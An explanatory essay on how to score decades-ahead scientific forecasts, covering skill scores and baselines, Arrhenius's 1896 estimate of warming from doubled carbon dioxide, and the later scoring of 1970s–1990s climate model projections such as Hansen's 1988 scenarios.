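# How accurate were early quantitative scientific forecasts made decades in advance?

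## How to score a forecast made decades ahead

Long-range forecasts predict what the world will be like ten or more years ahead, and scientists have often made them with numbers since the 1890s. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much changes in atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm or cool the Earth. Later researchers made numerical forecasts about the ozone layer, world population, nuclear power, oil production, computer chips and machine intelligence. Many of the target dates have passed, so anyone can now compare those forecasts with the outcomes. The results matter because people are acting on forecasts for 2050 that nobody can check yet, including forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

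Old forecasts are hard to score just by comparing the predicted number with the actual one. They usually rest on assumptions that were never meant as predictions, and an accurate forecast shows little skill if anybody could have made it.

### Forecasts and projections

A projection is a calculation of what will happen if stated assumptions hold, such as a given path of emissions or birth rates. A forecast is a projection whose assumptions the author thinks realistic. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American review of world population forecasts, takes this distinction from a demographers' dictionary but notes that usage is looser in practice. Some demographers avoid the word "forecast" because it suggests too much confidence, but many of their readers treat the middle variant of any set of projections as a forecast. Whether an old number was called a projection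 or a forecast is therefore a poor guide to how people used it.

A driver with 240 kilometres to go assumes she will average 80 kilometres an hour and tells her host to expect her in three hours. Roadworks hold her to an average of 60, so the trip takes four. The unconditional accuracy of her forecast is how close it came to the outcome, including the effect of errors in her assumptions. It is poor, because she was out by an hour, a quarter of the journey time. Its conditional accuracy is how close it would have come if she had used the speed she actually drove. At 60 kilometres an hour the calculation gives four hours, which is exactly right, so her error came entirely from the speed she assumed.

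People who planned around a forecast need the unconditional score, which measures how closely the forecast matched what happened. People deciding whether to use the model again need the conditional score, which measures how well the model would have done with the right inputs. Climate scientists are concerned with the conditional score when they argue, as Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) do in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, that modellers "cannot be expected to accurately project future emissions", which depend on politics, technology and growth. They score each old model both ways, comparing projected with observed warming first over time and then per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases or another driver.

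Conditional scoring is easy to abuse, though, because a forecaster whose number was wrong can always relabel the part that failed as an assumption. That defence is valid only if the forecaster stated the assumption at the time and predicting it was someone else's job. An economist who set out to forecast electricity demand, for example, cannot claim afterwards that the growth of demand was an assumption.

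### Kinds of error

Two averages summarise the errors in a batch of forecasts. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. Mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the percentage errors, regardless of direction. If a demographer forecasts 110 million people for one country and 90 million for another, and both turn out to have 100 million, the bias is zero and the mean absolute percentage error is 10 per cent. In an example of ten temperature forecasts from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, the bias is only 0.8°C, although the forecasts missed by 2.8°C on average. The National Research Council points out that errors also cancel in world population totals, which add up countries whose errors run in both directions.

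Mistakes can also cancel inside a single forecast. If the driver misreads the distance as 200 kilometres and expects to average 50 kilometres an hour, she forecasts four hours. She actually drives 240 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, which also takes four hours. Compensating errors are two or more mistakes in opposite directions that leave the final number nearly right. The conditional score reveals them. With her true speed, the driver's calculation gives three hours and twenty minutes, which is 40 minutes too short. Hausfather and colleagues found something close to this in several climate models of the early 1970s. Leaving out the oceans' slow uptake of heat pushed the models' projected warming up, and leaving out every warming agent except carbon dioxide pushed it down, so their temperature projections came out in line with observations.

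A structural error comes from a process missing from the model rather than a wrong value in it. If a driver calculates her travel time from speed and distance, but the road ends at a river where she has to wait for a ferry, better estimates of speed or distance won't account for the wait. Some structural error is unavoidable. "No model (or discourse) can include all variables and relationships", according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Structural errors are troublesome because the usual way of expressing uncertainty, running the model with high and low values of each input, gives a range that leaves them out.

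Some forecasts are self-defeating because they lead people to act in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a radio station predicts a traffic jam at five o'clock, so drivers leave early and the road stays clear. The sociologist Robert Merton described such "suicidal" prophecies in 1936. An unconditional score counts the traffic forecast as a false alarm, even though the warning was useful. For similar reasons, weather scientists distinguish the quality of a forecast from its value. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the reverse example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps nobody. The conditional score is fairer for a self-defeating forecast, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning, which nobody can measure.

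Forecasts that give probabilities need a different test, called calibration, which checks whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70 per cent forecast is compatible with either result. Good calibration does not prove insight either, since anyone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will be perfectly calibrated in the long run.

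### Skill, and the choice of baseline

A percentage error does not reveal whether the forecast was hard to make. For that the scorer needs a baseline method, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which a forecast must beat to show skill. The skill score is then

skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| / |baseline − outcome|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The formula is a special case of the general definition in Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, which takes the forecast's gain in accuracy over some reference method as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve. When the measure of accuracy is the size of the error, a perfect forecast has an error of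 zero, and the general definition reduces to the line above.

In an invented example, a quantity stood at 60 in 1960 and 100 in 1980, when a scientist forecast that it would reach 150 in 2000. The outcome was 144, so she missed by 6, or about 4 per cent. A baseline of "no change" predicts 100 and misses by 44, which gives her a skill of 1 − 6/44, or 0.86. But extending the 1960–1980 trend in a straight line predicts 140 and misses by only 4. Against that baseline her skill is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5, which means her forecast was less accurate than the straight line despite its small percentage error.

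"The trend continues" is ambiguous. If a quantity grew by two thirds over twenty years, a straight-line extrapolation adds the same amount over the next twenty, while a constant growth rate increases it by two thirds again.

| Baseline | Its figure for 2000 | Its error | Skill of the forecast of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 1980 | 100 | 44 | 0.86 |
| Same amount added again | 140 | 4 | −0.50 |
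| Same percentage growth again | 167 | 23 | 0.74 |

The same forecast and outcome have produced three verdicts under different baselines, so a scorer who chooses the baseline afterwards can choose the verdict. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, sensibly suggests using the simple rule that would have worked best on the record up to the date of the forecast. Weather forecasters usually use either the latest observation or the long-term average. Hausfather and colleagues score climate models against a baseline of no change, using a version of the formula based on errors in the trend. That was a demanding baseline for models of the early 1970s, because people then thought the world had been cooling for some decades, and extending that trend would have predicted further cooling. It is an easy baseline for a model published in 2001, after a long warming.

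The skill score can make a small error look very large when the baseline happens to be nearly right. If the outcome in the example had been 141, the ruler's forecast would have missed by 1 and the scientist's by 9, giving her a skill score of −8 for a forecast that was only 6 per cent out. It is therefore better to read the skill score alongside the plain error.

### Seven obstacles

Most old forecasts are not in a fit state to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation then called Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He did this partly to learn how far his employer should rely on its own long-range forecasts. His main finding was that past forecasting exercises teach very little, and he gave seven reasons.

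1. The wording is too vague. A forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is checkable. So is one from 1980 that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A forecast from 1964 promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and another from the same year had "reliable weather forecasts" arriving between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark those without first deciding what "high-IQ" and "reliable" mean.
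2. The wording is precise but the facts are missing. A 1980 forecast had 400 cities passing a million inhabitants by 2000. The answer depends on where a city ends, and the available sources gave figures for other years and not for 2000 itself.
3. Forecasters rarely state how confident they are. Getting half of one's predictions right is respectable at 50 per cent confidence and dismal at 90.
4. There is usually no baseline to compare with, so a scorer cannot tell hard forecasts from easy ones.
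5. The incentives to be accurate are weak or unclear. The best-known long-range studies that Muehlhauser had seen were never checked, as far as he could tell, by the people who made them or paid for them.
6. Even where one method did better than another, the studies lack the design, such as a randomised trial, that would show why.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts that matter to the reader now. They asked different sorts of questions, and the people answering had different training and methods.

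Numerical forecasts of quantities that somebody measured avoid the first two obstacles. The fourth can be partly overcome, because a scorer can use the data of the time to work out what extending a straight line would have predicted, though the scorer still has the freedom to cheat just described. The other four remain. Few of the scientists whose forecasts appear in the following sections attached a probability to their number, and none took part in an experiment.

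### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser also complains that most argument about long-range forecasting is anecdotal. Writers cite a few forecasts that look prescient to show that it is possible, or a few that failed to show that it isn't. Examples of both are easy to find. If a hundred people guess blindly at some future quantity, and each has a one in twenty chance of being close, about five will be, and thirty years later those five will have reputations as good forecasters.

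A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. In 1975 the geochemist Wallace Broecker published a paper asking whether the world was on the brink of a pronounced global warming. He predicted that a natural cooling was about to give way to a warming that carbon dioxide would amplify, and the warming began within two years. People called him the "Father of Global Warming", but in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) wrote that his analysis had been flawed and that he had done little to earn the nickname. RealClimate (2019) rates a 1972 projection by J. S. Sawyer as the most accurate of the early ones but calls its success "somewhat fortuitous".

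The solution is to set the inclusion criteria first and then score every forecast that meets them. Hausfather and colleagues did this for temperature by searching for every paper published before the early 1990s that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. They found eleven papers containing fourteen projections. Few other fields have been searched this systematically. The closest equivalents are studies that score hundreds of technology forecasts at once.

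Even when every forecast in a set is scored, the results depend on how hard the chosen questions were. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored judgments that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that it was easy to rate Pakistan a likelier nuclear power than Iceland. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 at 25 years and generalists 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect sorting of the countries that went nuclear from those that did not. It attributes such high scores to some mixture of easy questions and gifted forecasters.

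The cases in the following sections had to meet three conditions: the forecast includes a number, it looks decades ahead, and somebody has since measured the outcome, or enough of it to judge the forecast. The last condition probably makes the record look better than it is, because people keep good statistics on things that are steady and well understood, such as the size of the human population, and those are easier to forecast. The selection also favors famous forecasts, since forgotten ones are hard to find.

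A handful of cases chosen this way can show that accurate forecasts over several decades are possible, and in detail how particular forecasts went wrong, but it cannot give the success rate of long-range forecasts in general. Even if ten cases were drawn at random, eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. These cases were not drawn at random, and they are not independent, because climate models share their physics and population forecasts share their method. Small samples also distort skill scores. Wheatcroft shows that when two methods are equally good, a skill score based on squared errors should average zero, but in his example it averages −0.25 over ten forecasts.

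Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, observes that today's climate models cannot be tested over several decades because those decades have not happened. This limit remains whichever cases are chosen. She could test an early model, found that it had skill, and thought it reasonable to expect at least as much from its successors. That inference is fair when the successor is a better version of the same model, but much weaker when the subject or method is new.

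## Arrhenius and the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide

Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Arrhenius made the first estimate in 1896, calculating 5 to 6 °C in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* ("carbonic acid" was then the usual name for carbon dioxide). The modern figure is about 3 °C. People often cite the 1896 paper as a remarkably early success.

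Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, not to forecast anything. In the early 1890s, members of the Stockholm Physics Society, which he had founded, argued about what had caused them. One member, the geologist Arvid Högbom, had studied how volcanoes supply carbon dioxide and how rocks and oceans remove it. He concluded that the air could once have held several times more of the gas, or much less. Arrhenius wanted to know whether a drop in carbon dioxide could have frozen Europe. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, reports that the work took most of 1895 and between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations by hand.

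### The calculation

Warm ground gives off infrared radiation, and water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb part of it on its way to space. Arrhenius first had to find out how much. Nobody had measured this for a body as cool as the Earth, and he could not afford the apparatus, so he used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the moon. Langley had made them to estimate the moon's temperature, using a rock salt prism to spread the rays into 21 groups. Rays from a low moon pass through more air, and therefore more carbon dioxide, than rays from a high one, and the amount of water vapour in their path also varies with the weather. By comparing nights, Arrhenius worked out how strongly each gas absorbed each group of rays. The data were rough, and in three cases a gas appeared to strengthen the rays passing through it. Arrhenius called this "a physical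 absurdity" and set the absorption in those cases to zero.

He then worked out what the absorption does to the temperature of the ground, treating the atmosphere as a single layer. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, a commentary on the paper by two climate scientists, write the energy balance for such a layer in a form equivalent to

absorbed sunlight = (1 − a/2) × σT⁴

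where T is the temperature of the ground in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and a is the share of the ground's heat that the air absorbs. The layer sends half of the heat it absorbs up to space and half back down, hence a/2. The sunlight does not change, so when a goes up, T has to go up as well. Arrhenius's average for the whole Earth was a = 0.785. Raising that to 0.83 would warm ground at 15 °C by 2.7 °C.

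His full equation also allowed for reflection by snow, sea and clouds, and for the heat carried by winds and currents. He assumed that cloud cover and these heat flows would not change. He solved the equation for patches of the Earth 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude, in each of four seasons, using published temperature charts and about 780 humidity measurements that he collected himself.

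Arrhenius also included an indirect effect of carbon dioxide, which climate scientists call the water-vapour feedback. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which absorbs more heat and warms the ground further. He assumed that relative humidity, the vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold, stays constant. He calculated the warming with the old amount of vapour, worked out how much vapour the warmer air would contain, and calculated the warming again. In *Die physikalischen Grundlagen*, Arrhenius (1909) attributed slightly more than half of a 5 °C cooling to the loss of carbon dioxide itself and the rest to the loss of vapour.

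In 1896 Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause a warming of about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C at 60 degrees north. These figures were extrapolations, because Langley's data covered only carbon dioxide levels from two thirds to one and a half times those of the day. Arrhenius warned that his results for larger increases were probably too high. In his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908), he gave 4 °C for a doubling and 8 °C for a quadrupling. Popular histories sometimes mix up the two estimates. For example, the educational website Windows to the Universe dates the 4 °C estimate to 1896.

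Arrhenius calculated that lowering carbon dioxide to 55 to 62 per cent of its 1890s level would cool the latitudes between 40 and 50 degrees north by 4 to 5 °C, the amount geologists thought was needed to explain the ice ages. If the air held 300 parts per million in the 1890s, the lower level would be 165 to 186 parts per million. Archer and Pierrehumbert put the actual ice-age level at 180 to 200. The agreement is partly luck, because much of the cooling came from ice sheets that reflected sunlight, an effect his table left out. He also dismissed the theory that changes in the Earth's orbit set off the ice ages, a revised form of which scientists now accept.

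### From carbon dioxide to degrees

Arrhenius noticed a regularity in his results. Increasing carbon dioxide by half warmed the Earth by about 3.4 °C, and increasing it by half again added nearly the same amount. Equal percentage increases therefore give equal steps of warming, or in modern notation

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one and S is the climate sensitivity. The logarithm counts doublings. It is 1 for a doubling, 2 for a quadrupling and 0.585 for an increase of half. Climate scientists now reach the same formula through forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance. Each doubling adds about 4 watts per square metre, and each watt eventually warms the surface by S/4 degrees.

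In the table, the second column averages Arrhenius's latitude bands by area. A sensitivity of 5.5 °C reproduces his results closely.

| Carbon dioxide, as a multiple of the original | Arrhenius's average (°C) | Formula with S = 5.5 (°C) | Formula with S = 3 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 |

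The row for 1.5 roughly matches today's conditions, since carbon dioxide has risen by about half from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million. The Earth has warmed by about 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century, which is slightly less than the formula gives for a sensitivity of 3 °C and much less than it gives for 5.5 °C. This isn't a valid test of either figure, because the formula gives the eventual warming. The oceans take centuries to warm through, so some of the warming from today's carbon dioxide has yet to happen.

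Other greenhouse gases and aerosols also affect temperature. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), Hansen, Russell and colleagues put the forcing from all the greenhouse gases that people have added at 4.1 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide alone would cause about the same forcing. Carbon dioxide has risen only by half, and methane and other gases make up the difference. Aerosols, fine particles largely from burning coal and oil, reflect sunlight and cancel part of this warming, by an amount that is not known exactly. Dividing 1.4 by 0.585 gives 2.4 °C, but this figure includes all of these effects, so it is not a direct measurement of S.

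### How soon

The 1896 paper gives no date for any future warming. It mentions coal only in a passage translated from Högbom, who estimated that the world burned 500 million tons a year. Burning this coal added about a thousandth to the air's carbon dioxide each year, and he thought the weathering of rocks removed about as much. Arrhenius did suggest a date in a popular lecture in February 1896.

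Accounts differ on how long Arrhenius expected a doubling to take. Archer and Pierrehumbert say 1,000 years. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, says perhaps 3,000. Crawford gives 500 years, or 3,000 if the Earth had no oceans. That cannot be right, because oceans absorb carbon dioxide, so a doubling would take less time without them.

Arrhenius's own assumptions probably explain the confusion. If burning coal each year adds a thousandth of the air's original carbon dioxide, and all of it stays in the air, the amount rises by 50% in 500 years and doubles in 1,000. Arrhenius reckoned that the sea would absorb five sixths of the addition, so a 50% rise would take 3,000 years and a doubling 6,000. Crawford reports that he expected a warming of 3 to 4 °C over the period, which in his table corresponds to a 50% rise. The 3,000-year figure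 therefore most likely referred to a 50% rise with absorption by the oceans included, and the 500-year figure to the same rise without it.

Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose more than twenty times faster than Arrhenius expected. All Our Yesterdays' *December 11, 1895* (2022), a post on a climate history blog, gives 295 parts per million for 1895 and about 419 for 2022, an increase of 42 per cent in 127 years. Arrhenius had assumed that coal burning would stay at its 1896 level. Archer and Pierrehumbert think the assumption was reasonable, since projecting exponential growth far ahead takes "real courage of conviction, or wild-eyed alarmism".

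That is too generous, because world coal output had already been rising by roughly 4 per cent a year for decades. If Arrhenius had extended that rate and kept everything else the same, he would have forecast a 50 per cent rise in carbon dioxide in about 120 years. That forecast would have been accurate by luck, since fuel burning has grown more slowly than 4 per cent a year and the oceans have absorbed much less than the five sixths he assumed. Even so, extending the existing trend would have been much more accurate than his assumption about coal burning. By 1908 coal burning had increased noticeably, and Arrhenius partly corrected himself by suggesting that warming might appear within a few centuries.

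Arrhenius overestimated the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and he expected the gas to build up far more slowly than it has. Together, his 1896 figures imply that carbon dioxide would have risen by about 2 per cent by now, enough for an eventual warming of less than 0.2 °C. Neither he nor his readers had reason to worry about so little warming, and he thought his distant descendants would enjoy living "under a warmer sky".

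### The saturation objection

Most scientists soon decided that the warming would never come. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an experiment in which his assistant, Herr Koch, sent infrared radiation through a 30-centimetre tube of carbon dioxide. When Koch removed a third of the gas, the absorption fell by no more than 0.4 per cent. Ångström concluded that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. Water vapour also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths. According to RealClimate, a commentary in the American *Monthly Weather Review* of June 1901 used the result to warn geologists against Arrhenius's theory. Fifty years later a standard American reference work on meteorology still described the theory as abandoned.

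The measurement was poor. AIP cites a modern calculation that the absorption should have fallen by about 1 per cent, enough to matter for the climate. Carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly at a wavelength of about 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and less strongly further to either side. At the pre-industrial concentration, only the range from about 13.5 to 17 microns was saturated. Adding gas widens that range, and each doubling widens it by roughly the same amount, so warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that the gas is not completely saturated even on Venus, whose atmosphere has 300,000 times as much of it as the Earth's.

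Ångström's reasoning would have failed even with a perfect measurement, because the atmosphere, unlike the gas in Koch's tube, gets thinner, colder and drier with height. Heat escapes to space from high up, where there is little gas above to absorb it. Adding carbon dioxide raises the level from which heat escapes. The air there is colder, so it gives off less heat, and the Earth takes in more energy than it loses until everything below has warmed. If the air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre, raising that level by 150 metres warms the ground by about 1 °C. Water vapour cannot mask this, because the high air contains very little of it.

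Arrhenius replied to Ångström in a long paper, criticising Koch's measurement and pointing out the importance of the atmosphere's dry upper layers. Other scientists seem to have either overlooked it or failed to understand it.

### Later estimates

In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4 °C of warming, but he published the result in a journal that few meteorologists read. Seven years later Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby, estimated 2 °C. His method was in some ways a step back. *The Sky is Rising!*, another commentary by Archer and Pierrehumbert, points out that he held air temperature fixed and left out the water-vapour feedback.

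Callendar's main contribution was evidence that carbon dioxide was already rising. The concentrations he used for 1900 and 1935 were very close to those scientists later measured in air trapped in ice. His projections were much less accurate. He put the warming from fuel burning at 0.003 °C a year, whereas the world has warmed by about 0.02 °C a year since the 1970s. Like Arrhenius, he assumed that emissions would stay constant. He also thought the warming of the early twentieth century confirmed his theory, although scientists now attribute most of it to natural causes.

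In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald made the first calculation with accurate absorption data and a realistic atmosphere. They modelled a column of air in many layers and included convection, the rise of warm air from the surface, which Callendar had ignored. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed their column by 2.4 °C if relative humidity stayed constant, and by 1.3 °C if the amount of water vapour stayed constant. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared several newer models and estimated the warming at 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C.

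The centre of that range has hardly moved. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as Charney's range 42 years earlier. "Likely" here means a probability of at least two thirds. The report combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks with the warming since 1850 and evidence from ancient climates.

Hansen and colleagues argue for a higher figure, 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, based on newer evidence of how much the Earth warmed after the last ice age. In 2025 Hansen's group estimated 4.5 °C. Most climate scientists remain closer to 3 °C, but other recent evidence also counts against low values. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that climate models with a sensitivity below about 2.5 °C could not reproduce the increase in the Earth's energy imbalance that satellites have measured since 2001.

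### How much of it was luck

Arrhenius's estimate contained two large errors in opposite directions. Langley's measurements did not extend to the wavelengths around 15 microns, where carbon dioxide traps the most heat, and the absorption that Arrhenius inferred for the gas bears little resemblance to the true pattern. This raised his estimate. His single-layer model of the atmosphere lowered it, because it lacks the cold, dry upper air where carbon dioxide has the most effect. Archer and Pierrehumbert corrected one error at a time. They found that the single-layer model gives a warming of only about 1 °C with modern absorption data, while a modern model with Arrhenius's absorption data would give a figure far above the IPCC's range. They call his estimate "more lucky than right", and BibNum, a French site that publishes annotated historical papers, also calls its closeness to modern estimates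 fortuitous.

Climate scientists still use Arrhenius's method of balancing the energy at the top of the atmosphere and at the ground, and they still find that relative humidity stays roughly constant as the air warms. In his calculation, carbon dioxide itself caused "slightly more than half" of the warming, which agrees with the 56 per cent (1.3 out of 2.4 °C) in Manabe and Wetherald's model.

He also predicted that nights would warm more than days, land more than sea and the northern hemisphere more than the southern, and that melting snow would shift the greatest warming towards the poles. All of this has happened, though not always for the reasons he gave. He expected the land to warm more because it reflects less sunlight than the sea, but it warms more mainly because the sea takes up heat slowly and loses more of it through evaporation.

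A skill score gives a rough measure of Arrhenius's accuracy by comparing his error with that of a baseline forecast. The natural baseline is no warming, which is what most experts expected for half a century after Ångström. If the true sensitivity is 3 °C, Arrhenius's average of 5.4 °C was 80 per cent too high and scores 1 − 2.4/3, or 0.2. The score is slightly negative if the true value is 2.5 °C, and nearly 0.9 if it is Hansen's 4.8 °C. Arrhenius's 1908 estimate of 4 °C is more accurate than his earlier average for any true value below 4.7 °C, and scores 0.67 if the true value is 3 °C.

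## Global temperature projections since 1970

Arrhenius estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth but gave no date for it, so his estimate cannot be scored as a forecast. From 1970, scientists published projections of global temperature for specific years, along with the carbon dioxide levels they assumed. Hausfather and colleagues scored 17 of these projections, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the first three IPCC reports. The oldest models calculated a simple energy balance for the whole Earth. From 1988, some simulated the atmosphere, and later the oceans, on a three-dimensional grid.

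Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection with five records of observed temperature, from the year it was published through 2017, or until the projection ended if that was sooner. In ten of the 17 projections, the rate of warming was not statistically different from the observed rate. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

### Correcting for forcing

Most of the projections assumed that carbon dioxide would rise faster than it did, and several left out other greenhouse gases altogether. In eight of the 17, the assumed forcing was clearly stronger or weaker than the real one. To separate these errors from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing and expressed it as

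implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR stands for transient climate response, the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. It is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming up. If a model warms by 0.5 °C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85 °C. The same calculation with observed temperatures and the best estimates of actual forcing gives the figure to compare it with.

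After correcting for forcing, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. The average skill score was 0.69 with or without the correction, which raised some scores and lowered others. The number of matches probably rose partly because the actual forcing is uncertain, mainly due to aerosols, and this uncertainty widens the margin within which a projection counts as a match.

The baseline for these scores is a forecast of no temperature change, which misses all of the observed warming. A score is therefore roughly 1 minus the percentage error, and an average of 0.69 means a typical projection was off by about 30 per cent. The table lists ten of the projections.

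| Projection | Years scored | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
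| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

### The worst and the best

S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider made the least accurate projection, which predicted about a fifth of the warming that occurred. Their model gave a climate sensitivity of 0.8 °C. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, traces most of the error to two missing processes. The model did not let the upper atmosphere adjust to the extra carbon dioxide and ignored the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider himself pointed out the problem in 1975. He redid the calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981, and the new projection scored 0.76.

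The most accurate projection of warming over time also dates from 1981. James Hansen's group at NASA used a sensitivity of 2.8 °C and, unlike most modellers of the 1970s, allowed for the time the oceans take to warm. They calculated that the carbon dioxide added between 1880 and 1980 would have warmed the Earth by 0.5 °C if the oceans stored no heat, but by only 0.25 °C if heat mixed down into deeper water. They predicted that the warming would stand out from natural fluctuations by the end of the century, which was a bold forecast because the northern hemisphere had cooled by about 0.5 °C between 1940 and 1970.

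Their Scenario 1, which assumed fast growth in energy use, scored 0.93. Some of this was luck, because the scenario's forcing differed clearly from the actual forcing, and it scored only 0.74 on warming per unit of forcing. Scenario 2a, which used the same model with slower energy growth, projected too little warming but scored higher once differences in forcing are accounted for.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

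Hansen's next projection became far more famous because he presented it to the US Congress in June 1988. In *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) used a three-dimensional model that divided the Earth into boxes of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude. They ran it with three greenhouse gas scenarios. Scenario A assumed rapid growth in emissions, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. They described Scenario B, which lay in between, as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

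Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 per cent. If the observed warming is 1, Scenario B projected 1.54 and a forecast of no change projected 0, so the simple formula gives

skill = 1 − |1.54 − 1| / |0 − 1| = 0.46

The published score, 0.48, differs slightly because Hausfather and colleagues took the median of comparisons with several temperature records and used root-mean-square errors.

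The forcing in Scenario B grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Dividing the ratio of projected to observed warming, 1.54, by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 per cent too much per unit of forcing. This is a skill of 0.79, which matches the published figure. The assumed gases therefore account for about three fifths of the error. Hansen's group had carbon dioxide nearly right but expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and spray cans.

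The remaining 21 per cent difference is small enough to be consistent with the observations, but part of it was probably a real fault in the model, whose climate sensitivity was 4.2 °C. Another part arises because the model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature at sea, which makes the model trends about 7 per cent higher.

The correction doesn't work well for Scenario C. Its forcing stayed almost constant after 2000, but the model kept warming because the oceans were still responding to earlier emissions. Dividing that warming by a very small change in forcing gives a misleadingly high TCR. This lowers the score to 0.28, although the physics is the same as in the other two scenarios.

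A forecast made in 1988 could also beat a no-change baseline fairly easily. In NASA's current temperature record, a straight line fitted to 1970–1987 rises by about 0.18 °C per decade. The world then warmed by about 0.20 °C per decade up to 2017, so extending that line would have been much more accurate than Scenario B. But in 1988 forecasters had little reason to start the line in 1970 unless they already believed that greenhouse gases had become the main influence on temperature. A line fitted to the whole record from 1880 rises by only about 0.05 °C per decade, and Scenario B has a skill of about 0.3 against that baseline.

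### Right for the wrong reasons

Several models of the early 1970s ignored the oceans' delay and every gas except carbon dioxide, and these two errors largely cancelled. The clearest case is the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which scores 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. His model warmed roughly 60 per cent too much per unit of forcing, so his forcing must have been about a third too low for the temperature to come out nearly right. In 2000, anyone judging the model by its temperatures alone would have thought it one of the best available.

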